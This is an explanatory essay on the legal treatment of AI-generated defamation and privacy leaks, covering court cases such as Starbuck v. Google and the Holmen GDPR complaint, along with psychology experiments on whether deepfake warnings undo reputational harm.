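On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She took the allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. That test is very easy to meet in Delaware. In *Can AI Libel You?*, a recorded discussion, law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) call the state's rules on this point unusually permissive.

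The allegation about readers shows how little is required at this stage. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. His complaint relies partly on an answer from Google's own chatbot, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that Starbuck could not reasonably call the chatbot a serial fabricator and also rely on its count. The number is nearly worthless as evidence, because a language model can invent a user count as easily as a conviction. Adams nevertheless accepted it for now, because the system might have kept such a record and reported it correctly.

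Two other allegations are more useful. In one, a woman asked Starbuck whether all those women had really accused him, because a member of her mothers' group had pulled up a Google AI "biography" while they discussed whether to support his business causes. In the other, a stranger told him that, according to Google AI, he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. If Starbuck can find these two people and they testify, he will have evidence that Walters lacked, but his lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them could be a problem.

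Google also relied on Walters. Adams found that case different because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams declined to consider the effect of Google's warnings because they did not appear in the complaint and nobody had shown which users saw which warning. Two letters from Starbuck's lawyers were relevant to actual malice. They were sent to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements. Adams did not have the letters, but they might have listed the same falsehoods and reached the people who could have fixed them.

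Google argued that damage should be judged under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume harm. Adams held that Starbuck's alleged fear of attacks on himself and his family was enough under that law too, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as damage in a defamation case.

The decision leaves nearly every other question open. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that question. The opinion does not establish that anyone at Google acted with actual malice or that Google's disclaimers fail. It also does not address Section 230, the US statute that shields websites from liability for content provided by others, because Google's motion did not raise it. Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, while Quinn Emanuel regards the question as unsettled.

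### Wolf River Electric and other cases

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, has the clearest claim to financial damage. It values the contracts that customers cancelled at hundreds of thousands of dollars and seeks at least $110 million in total. According to Haynes Boone, the AI Overview presented the invented lawsuit as an ongoing case over deceptive sales practices.

The case differs from Walters in almost every respect that mattered to Cason. The readers were ordinary people searching the web, who had no legal complaint to check the summary against. The summary appeared next to links to sources, which made it look checked, although the company alleges that the sources did not support it. Wolf River will need to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private figure. The company sued in March 2025. The case moved to federal court, and in January 2026 a federal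 judge sent it back to state court without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

Other cases have gone to arbitration or settled. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 because a Bing summary had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so it may never produce a published ruling. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, over claims that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, settled in August 2025. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

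The January 2026 class action against xAI applies defamation law to images. The woman who brought it argues that Grok's pictures gave the false impression that someone had taken sexualised photographs of her. Because her claim depends on viewers believing the photographs are real, a visible "AI-generated" mark might defeat it even if the pictures were otherwise unchanged. In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in 2024, partly because ChatGPT had credited it with content it never published, including an interview that never took place. ChatGPT had not falsely accused ANI of anything, but readers who believed the agency had invented an interview would have reason to trust it less.

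### Whether a general notice defeats every claim

AI companies attach general notices to their products, usually some version of "AI can make mistakes". If such a notice prevents any output from being defamatory, these lawsuits will all fail. According to Eric Goldman's blog, if the disclaimers in Walters are enough on their own, "this litigation genre is moot". OpenAI's brief did not quite claim that a notice alone is enough, but it contains most of the steps in that argument.

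A statement defames only if a reasonable reader could take it as describing actual facts. Both sides in Walters accepted this rule.

The ruling then holds that judges must read a statement in context and give weight to any cautionary words. That is also good law, but most of the decisions OpenAI cited involved caution about a particular claim. In one, the text was full of phrases such as "could" and "we believe". Walters replied that those cases were about opinions and predictions, whereas ChatGPT had stated as fact that he embezzled money, under a notice that covered everything it produced. One of OpenAI's cases, Eros v. Mangrove Partners, did involve a disclaimer about the accuracy of all the information in a publication, so the precedents are less one-sided than Walters claimed. Walters had support from Smith v. Stewart, a 2008 Georgia decision about a novel with a character who resembled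 a woman the author knew. The court held that calling a book fiction does not by itself rule out defamation if readers could still reasonably take parts of it as true of a real person.

The reader must also have seen the notice. OpenAI could prove that Riehl had, and could even show the dates when he accepted the terms. This will be harder to prove for someone who glances at a summary above the search results, and impossible for someone who reads a screenshot of it.

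The most doubtful step is the next one, that a reader who knows an answer may be wrong will not take it as a statement of fact. People often act on sources they know to be fallible. Suppose that the parent who asked about the teacher reads the notice and concludes that one in ten of the chatbot's answers about people is wrong. She would still be 90% sure that a court had convicted the teacher of assaulting a pupil, and she would ask for a different class even if she were much less sure. Starbuck argues that the tools would be worthless if users had to research every answer before relying on it. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway.

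Companies that sell a product as a source of information invite people to believe it, and a disclaimer in small print cannot undo that for every sentence the product produces. Otherwise a newspaper could print "this newspaper may contain errors" on every page and never lose a libel case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which advises both AI companies and potential claimants, thinks courts may not let disclaimers defeat every claim, because companies increasingly market these tools as accurate research assistants.

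An article published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, soon after the Walters ruling defends the decision on the ground that it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. This is a sensible reason to count a warning in a company's favour, though it doesn't show that readers heed the warning. Cason's worry about strict liability is also reasonable, but the fault element already deals with it. A developer that takes proper care can win because it wasn't at fault, without anyone pretending that users don't believe what they read.

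The warnings could also hurt a company. Walters argued that by telling users that ChatGPT makes things up, OpenAI had admitted to knowingly spreading falsehoods, which would be actual malice. Cason instead treated the warnings as evidence of good faith. She was probably right, because knowing that some answers will be false is different from knowing that a particular answer is false. A company that has received a letter about a specific falsehood, as Google allegedly had, is in a weaker position.

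A general notice is best treated as one piece of evidence about how a reasonable reader would have taken the answer. It counts for more when the reader is an experienced user with the real document open, and for very little when the reader has no other source.

### The teacher and the minister

The table applies the American test to the teacher's conviction and the minister's umbrella-tax parody.

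| Element | Teacher's invented conviction | Minister's captioned parody |
|---|---|---|
| Reached someone else | Yes, one parent | Yes, the account's followers |
| False statement of fact | Yes, unless the chatbot's general notice defeats it | No, since the caption and the joke make its nature plain |
| Fault | Negligence, which is hard to prove | The maker knew it was false |
| Damage | Depends on what the parent does | None to speak of |

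If the two claims fail, they will fail for different reasons. The satirist knew that the minister never announced the tax, so his defence depends on the caption and setting showing readers that he was joking. The tax would also have to be something that damages a minister's good name, which is doubtful. In the teacher's case, the statement is clearly false, but nobody at the company knew about it. After Walters, she would need expert evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and few teachers could afford that.

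The teacher's damages are uncertain too. A conviction for assaulting a pupil is probably a matter of public concern, so she could not rely on presumed damages unless she proved actual malice. Otherwise she would have to show actual injury, which for a private claimant in American law can include humiliation and mental anguish. The only evidence may be one parent's chat history. If the parent moves her child to another class and tells no one why, the teacher will never know she has anything to sue over.

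### What the belief test leaves out

Defamation law deals badly with copies of satire that have lost their label. Each person who repeats a defamatory statement is responsible for the repetition, so anyone who crops the caption off a parody and posts it as real could be liable. Suppose the satirical video shows the minister confessing to bribery, an anonymous user removes the caption, and someone else forwards the clip to a family chat in good faith. The satirist published an obvious joke, and the person who forwarded the clip did not act with actual malice. People believe the confession, which is the injury the law is meant to address, but the only person at fault is the anonymous user, whom the minister can't find.

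Quinn Emanuel notes that saved chatbot prompts and answers may reveal whether a user had reason to doubt a claim before passing it on.

Insinuation is harder for judges to assess than a flat accusation. American law allows claims over false implications, though the rules differ from state to state. The Bing summary about Battle shows why such claims are needed. It described the aerospace educator accurately, then used the word "however" to introduce the other man's criminal record. Both descriptions were true of the men they belonged to, but together they implied that the educator had the criminal record. Acknowledged fabrications can also carry insinuations, though they are even further from statements of fact. Nobody who read the Hustler advertisement believed the outhouse story, but a reader could have come away thinking slightly less of Falwell, with no false belief about any event for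 a court to identify. Psychologists have run experiments on whether known fakes affect people's opinions in this way.

The test also leaves out distress that doesn't come from lost standing. Starbuck can rely on his fear under Tennessee law, but only because he alleges false statements of fact and fears how people who believe them might behave. Even where distress counts as damage, a plaintiff still needs a false statement of fact. The student is very distressed, but her picture is labelled, so she has no such statement to sue over. She would probably lose a defamation case for the same reason that Falwell lost his libel claim, which is why some legislatures have written intimate-image laws that do not depend on anyone being deceived.

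## Leaks of true private information, and how they differ

The clinic patient cannot sue for defamation, because the diagnosis the chatbot disclosed to a stranger was correct. Any claim he has comes from privacy or data protection law. Those laws cover true information, and some also cover false information, so people about whom an AI system has made false statements can sometimes use them too.

### How an AI system leaks a true fact

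Some leaks start in the training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web, and a model can later reproduce parts of it. Computer scientists call this memorisation, but Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody intends it, because training treats the passages that a model later repeats no differently from the rest. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, also describes approximate memorisation, where a model restates a passage in other words.

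Personal details are common in training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4 English, a 305-gigabyte public collection of web text that developers often use. Some material should never have been online. Lee and colleagues mention a California artist who found photos that she believed were part of her private medical record. The photos were in LAION, an image collection that developers used to train the picture generator Stable Diffusion.

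An AI system can also pass on information from a source it is connected to, or from another user. The clinic's chatbot did this with the patient's record. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The risk grows with AI agents, which carry out tasks using someone's email, calendar and files. For example, an agent writing to a client may include something it read in a private message.

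People do not always agree on whether such a message is a leak. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge pairs of messages that AI agents had written in invented scenarios. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information. The disagreement is unsurprising, because whether sharing a fact is a betrayal can depend on who is told. The data don't show how often leaks happen, because they cover only scenarios in which agents had leaked something.

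Finally, a model can work out a private fact that nobody has disclosed. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks other than memorisation, describes an April 2025 trend in which people uploaded photos of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place correctly.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) measured how often models can infer who wrote a text. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, and the model had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. It named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Reviewers expect authors not to learn who they are, so each correct answer leaks true private information, even though no record was released.

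The figure does not apply to everyone, because accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen in training, and academic reviewers publish a lot. When Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was given texts by people it rated as unknown to it, it identified the writer less than 2% of the time. So far, this method poses little risk to someone who has published almost nothing online.

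### The law that protects true facts

In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that people should be able to stop others from describing their private lives, even accurately, so truth should be no defence to a privacy claim. Defamation law protects reputation, but privacy law protects people's control over who knows what about them, and an accurate disclosure takes that control away.

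The American version is the tort of public disclosure of private facts. Most states that recognise it follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The claimant must show that the defendant publicised a matter of private life, that this would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that the matter was not of legitimate public concern.

This tort would protect few people from AI leaks. It requires "publicity", which means telling the public at large, or so many people that the fact is almost certain to become public knowledge. The patient would probably lose because the chatbot told only one stranger, although one reader is enough for defamation. He would do better to sue the clinic for breach of medical confidentiality, where his state allows it. The tort also does not protect facts that are already public, so it would do little for someone whose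 home address a model copied from an open web page. The First Amendment limits it further. In Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), the Supreme Court overturned an award against a newspaper that had named a rape victim, because the paper had lawfully obtained the name from a police report.

English law is more generous to claimants. In Campbell v MGN (2004), the model Naomi Campbell won damages from the Daily Mirror for publishing details of her treatment at Narcotics Anonymous and photographs of her outside a meeting. The case shaped the modern tort of misuse of private information. A court first decides whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, then weighs that privacy against the other side's freedom of expression. Health details are a standard example of private information, and the claimant need not show that they reached the public. The patient might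 still struggle to show "misuse". In Warren v DSG Retail (2021), the High Court held that a company that merely fails to keep hackers out has not misused its customers' information. A clinic whose own chatbot discloses a diagnosis has done more than that, though this is open to dispute.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader still. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, even if it is already public, and sets stricter conditions for health data. It applies to storing and using data as well as disclosing it. People can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the distress does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, though the claimant must still show some damage. Even if the stranger took the diagnosis for a mistake, the patient has a good claim under these rules, since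 he may reasonably worry about who else has seen it.

### Where privacy law covers falsehoods

False light is an American privacy tort that lets people sue over false portrayals of them to the public. The portrayal must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and under the *Restatement* the defendant must have acted with actual malice. Unlike a defamatory statement, the portrayal need not damage the person's reputation.

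A flattering falsehood can therefore qualify. In Time, Inc. v. Hill (1967), a case under a New York privacy statute, a family sued over a Life magazine story that misrepresented what had happened to them. Escaped convicts had held the family hostage but treated them politely. Life linked their ordeal to a play in which the family suffered violence and fought back bravely. The Supreme Court set aside the family's award because the jury had not been told that it must find knowing or reckless falsehood.

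The false light tort helps few subjects of AI falsehoods. It requires the same wide publicity as public disclosure, so the teacher cannot use it while only one parent has seen the false claim that she was convicted. Actual malice is as hard to prove as in a defamation case. Companies such as Wolf River Electric cannot use the tort because they have no personal privacy to invade. Several states, including Florida, Texas and Minnesota, do not recognise it. It also does little for the student with the labelled fake nude, because a viewer who reads the label is not told anything false about her.

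In McKennitt v Ash (2006), the folk singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend who had written a book about her. The English Court of Appeal held that the question was whether the information was private, not whether it was true. So a defendant cannot escape liability by proving that the intimate details were false.

This rule depends on the subject matter. Health is private whether or not a diagnosis is true, so a person may have a claim if a chatbot invents a diagnosis for them. Criminal convictions are normally public because courts sit in public, so the teacher's invented conviction would probably fall outside the tort, although it could do her far more damage. English judges are also wary of claimants who use privacy law to avoid the defences to defamation when their real complaint is about reputation.

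### The accuracy principle and the Holmen complaint

The GDPR covers the teacher's situation more directly. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb (2025), an Austrian data protection campaign group, based Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint against OpenAI on this accuracy principle. It filed the complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

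According to ChatGPT's answer, two of Holmen's sons, aged seven and ten, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. In this account, Holmen had murdered them, had tried to murder a third son and was serving 21 years. Holmen has never been accused of any crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one.

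noyb did not have to identify a reader who believed this. The complaint mentions only that Holmen was deeply troubled and that the story could harm him if it spread in his home town. Nor does noyb accept that a general notice about mistakes excuses the company. In its statement noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), one of its lawyers argues that a disclaimer cannot remove a legal duty. The complaint goes further and treats OpenAI's warning about inaccurate output as an admission that the system cannot comply. That is a neat reversal of Walters, where similar warnings helped OpenAI win. But the GDPR requires reasonable steps, not perfection, and OpenAI could argue that warnings and better models are reasonable steps.

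OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer produces this story about Holmen. noyb argues that the false data may still be inside the model, and has asked for a fine and an order to delete the output and adjust the model. It is unclear what deleting the data would involve, because the murder story was not stored in a file and the model might produce something else about him later. When noyb complained earlier about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI argued that it could block an answer but not correct it.

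It is also uncertain whether an invented statement about a person is personal data. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On this test, Holmen's invented conviction should count as personal data, because ChatGPT presented it as fact. A short story with Holmen as the villain might not, and the minister's captioned parody probably would not.

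No authority has ruled on any of this. noyb tried to keep the complaint in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office made no real decisions and accusing the Irish regulator of protecting companies by failing to act. The Irish regulator became the lead authority anyway. noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it, and the last entry in its record is dated 30 June 2025.

| Law | Does truth defeat the claim? | Does it cover falsehoods? | Who must have received the information? |
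|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Yes | Yes, only falsehoods | One other person |
| Public disclosure of private facts (US) | No | No | The public |
| False light (US) | Yes | Yes, only falsehoods | The public |
| Misuse of private information (England) | No | Yes, if the subject matter is private | One person can be enough |
| GDPR | Only a claim about accuracy | Yes, if they count as personal data | Nobody |

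### A guess that happens to be right

Suppose a man's colleague asks a chatbot why the man has been off work. The chatbot has no evidence about his health. It makes up an answer, bipolar disorder, and by chance he has it.

This fits the definition of a true leak, even though the chatbot never had his medical record. An engineer would therefore find no breach, and the chatbot would pass a test for differential privacy.

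He has no defamation claim, because the statement is true, even though the chatbot had no basis for it. Nor can he complain under the GDPR that the data is inaccurate. But the GDPR also restricts the use of health data, and in a 2023 case about Meta the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation's ban on processing such sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In England, the rule in McKennitt v Ash would also make it irrelevant that the chatbot was right by chance.

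Those rules seem right to treat correct and incorrect guesses alike. If a chatbot attributes bipolar disorder to 100 people and two of them have it, the same behavior has produced 98 falsehoods and two leaks. The company could tell them apart only by finding out everyone's medical history, which would be worse. It is simpler to stop the chatbot from diagnosing private individuals at all. A developer who tests for leaks by checking outputs against real records would miss the 98 falsehoods, and one who tests for false statements would miss the two leaks.

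### When a reader cannot tell

Most readers will never know whether they have seen a leak or an invention, because they can't look up private facts. The details they can check, such as a home town or a job, are usually public.

In the study of anonymous reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more. Even this very accurate model therefore made a false accusation in about one of every eight confident answers. A researcher might paste in a harsh review of a rejected paper and get a colleague's name. If the colleague didn't write the review, the model has made up a grievance between them rather than exposed a secret, but the researcher will treat the colleague the same way in either case.

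Developers can't always tell leaks from inventions either. Staufer treats personal data in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as Holmen, home town and Trondheim, which the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it. This is a sensible way to find memorised facts that people want removed, but it would find Trondheim and miss the invented murders, which the model never learned from anything. A company that handled deletion requests this way would deal with leaks but not inventions.

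False statements and leaks of true information also need different remedies. Correcting a false statement helps its subject somewhat, but the patient's diagnosis is true, so the patient instead needs the chatbot to stop repeating it and the people who have heard it to keep quiet.

### What the subject can say in reply

The teacher can answer the parent truthfully and completely by saying that there was no trial and the court has no record of one. This reveals nothing private, though it may be unpleasant and people may not believe her.

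A patient whose real diagnosis has leaked has no good reply when a colleague asks about it. He can confirm it, which completes the leak. He can deny it, which is a lie that he may have to keep up for years. Or he can refuse to discuss his health, which is honest, but people usually deny false rumours about themselves, so listeners may take his silence as a yes. Refusing protects him only if people know that he would also refuse to discuss a false rumour.

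People who lie about a private fact can also lose legal protection for it. Naomi Campbell had publicly denied taking drugs, and her lawyers accepted that the Daily Mirror was therefore entitled to report that she was an addict and was having treatment. She won only because the paper also published details of the treatment and photographs of her.

The English rule has a practical advantage here. Someone who sues for misuse of private information can object to a story without saying whether it is true, and a judge can sometimes let them sue anonymously. A man who sues for defamation in America over a false diagnosis may have to produce his medical records to show that he is well, and so lose the privacy he might have wanted to protect.

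### The liar's dividend

The patient can also claim that the chatbot made the information up. The stranger may well believe him, because people know that chatbots do this. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by genuine evidence can dismiss it as fake, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the *liar's dividend*.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested whether this works against real video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, one of two genuine clips of American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Some then read a statement, written for the experiment, in which the politician called the video a deepfake. The others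 read an apology.

On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who had read the lie were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

Comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look more effective, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in the ratings, and much of the rest may reflect the damage done by confessing. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mostly compared the lie with silence instead, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. False claims of misinformation raised support for politicians after written reports of a scandal. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.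 The claims mostly failed against video, though one version worked in one of the two video experiments. Those experiments date from 2021 and 2022, when convincing fakes were much rarer.

Chatbots usually leak text, and the excuse that the AI made it up works best for text. A patient whose medical information leaks doesn't have to lie, since he can remark that these systems invent things and let people draw their own conclusion. The excuse gives him a little protection, but it is much less welcome when the person using it has power. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence in war crimes trials, gives the example of a commander who answers a video of an unlawful order by suggesting that somebody cloned the voice. The suggestion can help the defence even if the judges never accept it.

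Doubt about AI doesn't protect everyone equally. Holmen worries about people who think "there is no smoke without fire", and for them one or two true details will outweigh the general knowledge that chatbots make mistakes. Blaming AI helps even less with a leaked photograph. A woman whose real intimate picture gets out can claim that an AI system made it, and her classmates may believe her, but they will still have the picture. Her claim helps only if people stop holding an image against her once they believe it is fake.

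## Whether people discount content they know is fake

Defamation law and rules that require labels on AI content rest on much the same assumption, that a false statement stops hurting its subject once readers know it is false. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1980s, at first with written stories and more recently with fake videos. Some have found that a falsehood keeps doing damage even when people know it is false, while others have found that a clear correction undoes nearly all of the damage.

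### The continued influence effect

In the standard experiment, participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire, one of which blames carelessly stored flammable materials. A later report withdraws that claim. When researchers then ask why the fire spread so quickly, many participants still mention the flammable materials.

In the *continued influence effect*, information still shapes people's judgements after they learn that it is false. The effect occurs even in people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

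In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) set out one explanation. People build a mental account of an event and update it as they learn more. If a correction rules out the cause of an event, such as a fire, it leaves a gap in the account. The gap is uncomfortable, so people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct one with a gap. Corrections that offer another cause, such as arson, can make the effect disappear, which supports this explanation.

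On this account, the damage from a false accusation depends partly on whether it explains something people had already wondered about. If the parent had no questions about the teacher, it should be easy to stop believing in her invented conviction for assaulting a pupil. If the parent had already wondered why she left her last school so suddenly, the conviction would answer that question, and a correction would leave it unanswered again.

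### Three experiments with fake confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They made their own fakes so that no participant could have seen them before.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a 60-second clip of John Carter, an invented local government official. The clip appears to have been filmed secretly in a bar, and in it he admits taking a bribe. The researchers filmed an actor playing the scene and used software to replace his face with another actor's. The control group watched the original film, with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

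Some participants first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning to be aware that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for somebody with no evidence. Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, so the researchers could count how many judged Carter guilty because of the video.

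Experiment 1 compared 75 people who saw the fake after a specific warning with a control group of 100. Of the people who were warned, 53.3% judged Carter guilty because of the video, against 12.0% of the control group. Fifty-two of the 75 thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 (53.8%) relied on it anyway. The 52 gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole group of 75, so thinking the video was fake made no visible difference to how guilty they thought he was. They also seem to have trusted what they saw more than the warning, since most gave something in the video, such as visual defects, as their reason for thinking it fake, and fewer than half mentioned the warning.

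The warned group also thought Carter was less suitable for public office than the control group did. The difference is a rough measure of the work a real official might lose.

Experiment 2 had 275 participants and tested no warning, a generic warning and a specific warning on both the fake and the original film. With no warning, 86.5% of those who saw the fake judged Carter guilty because of it, close to the 89.7% among those who saw the original. The generic warning reduced the figure for the fake to 62.5%, and the specific warning reduced it to 47.1%. The figure in the control group was 10.4%.

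Experiment 3, with 223 people in Britain, used a video in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. This time an AI system generated the whole video after training on three minutes of film of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among viewers given no warning, 87.5% believed the confession, compared with 56.0% of those given a specific warning. Of the 50 people who read the warning, 30 accepted that the video was fake, but half of those 30 still relied on it.

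### How much of the effect a warning removes

Experiment 2 is the only one of the three that allows a full calculation, because it included both an unlabelled fake and a control group. About 10.4% of people judged Carter guilty without hearing the confession, so that share has to be subtracted from the other figures before they are compared.

- Without a warning, the fake added 86.5 − 10.4 = 76.1 percentage points.
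- After a specific warning, it added 47.1 − 10.4 = 36.7 points.

The warning removed about half of the effect, since 36.7 is 48% of 76.1. The generic warning removed about a third, leaving 52.1 points.

The specific warning had a somewhat larger effect on average guilt ratings, which were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with it and −0.29 in the control group. The excess over the control group therefore fell from 2.43 to 0.91, or by 63%. The reduction is probably larger because some people who still thought Carter guilty after the warning were less sure of it.

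All of these figures are imprecise. Only 34 people saw the fake with the specific warning, and 16 of them judged Carter guilty. In a much larger group, the share could plausibly be between 31% and 63%, so the warning could remove between 30% and 70% of the effect.

The experiments may also overstate how much people rely on a fake they know about. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" answers together, so the people who "accepted" that the video was fake seem to include some who only leaned that way. Someone who thinks a confession is maybe fake can reasonably think that the man is maybe guilty. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, a detail from the last few seconds of the clip. This check makes sure that people watched, but it would also exclude a viewer who read the warning, decided that the video was worthless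 and stopped listening.

Clark and Lewandowsky worry most about their use of a fictional scenario. Carter does not exist, and participants met him only in a short introduction and a video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, just as people watching a crime film do not conclude that the murderer is innocent because the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out, although nothing in the written explanations suggests that anybody was confused in this way. A viewer of a fake about a real person would have other information to consider, such as the person's record and denial.

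Even so, the generic warning resembles the AI companies' notices at issue in cases such as Walters v. OpenAI. It told people that fakes exist without identifying any particular video as fake, just as a chatbot's notice tells users that some answers will be wrong without identifying which. Most people who read the warning still judged Carter guilty. A notice under a chatbot's text box is less conspicuous than a warning shown just before a video, and users see it so often that they may stop noticing it.

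### A warning and a discredited witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check on their results.

All participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash that had seriously injured a woman. Some then watched a fake podcast clip in which a supposed witness names the driver as Christian Whittaker, an invented local politician. The control group saw no video. Before watching the clip, half of its viewers read that it had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

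In both experiments the clip made people think Whittaker guiltier, and the warning reduced this effect without eliminating it.

The researchers also tried to make the witness less believable, to see whether that would strengthen the warning. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. British participants believed the version with the Indian accent more. The researchers suggest that people may notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when its accent is familiar.

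In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old convictions for fraud. The convictions made people less likely to blame Whittaker, but the convictions and the warning together removed only about half of the effect the clip had with the doctor as witness and no warning. The warning alone presumably removed less than half. It therefore seems to have worked less well than in Clark and Lewandowsky's study, and this experiment had much larger groups.

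The warning worked better on the doctor than on the socialite, perhaps because people had already discounted much of what the socialite said. Discrediting the speaker in a fake is also a bad remedy because, as Spearing and colleagues note, the speaker may be a real person whose face somebody used without permission. Bringing up her past would then harm a second person over something she never said.

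The warning's wording may explain part of the result. Telling people that a claim is "likely to be false" leaves them some room to think it true. They also weren't told who else could have been driving when the car crashed, if it wasn't Whittaker. Spearing and colleagues think this gap in the story helped the accusation persist.

### Labels on social media posts

Both sets of experiments showed people a hard-to-miss warning before the video. Labels on social media are usually smaller and appear beside the content. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 7,579 Americans, using real posts with misleading AI images.

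All the labels reduced belief in the posts, on average by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). By comparison, even Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning lowered guilt ratings by nearly a full standard deviation. The plain "AI-generated" label was among the weakest, lowering belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, and the "manipulated" label had about twice that effect. In the second experiment, a label saying both that AI made the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

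The "AI-generated" label made no clear difference to whether people said they would share or like the post. *From AI labels to trust*, an experiment on AI videos, similarly found that a label made a video seem less authentic but didn't directly change people's intention to share it. This is bad for the person shown, because the label can be lost each time the content is shared.

Platforms also leave many fakes unlabelled. In Indicator's first test, they correctly labelled only about a third. If every label halved a fake's effect, labelling at that rate would remove about a sixth of the total effect. This estimate is optimistic, because ordinary labels seem to be weaker than the laboratory warnings.

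### Thinking less of someone over a fake

In the experiments on Carter and Whittaker, people had to decide whether someone had done something. But a fake can also lower people's opinion of its subject without convincing them of any particular fact, as the Hustler parody of Jerry Falwell may have done.

In 2021, Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues used fakes of real politicians to test whether people discount content they know is fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study. More than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys over a week. In the fake-video groups, Americans saw Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appearing to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol, and Dutch participants saw Sybrand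 Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appearing to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

People rated both fake videos as much less believable than genuine ones, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell. The fall was largest among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents already thought poorly of them. Some participants then read a fact check that refuted the video point by point. This made them even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Showing people a general lesson on spotting fake news beforehand had almost no effect.

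Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. This limits the harm, at least for well-known politicians about whom people hear new things every day. A private person whose colleagues know little else about them might not recover so quickly, but the experiment can't show whether this is so.

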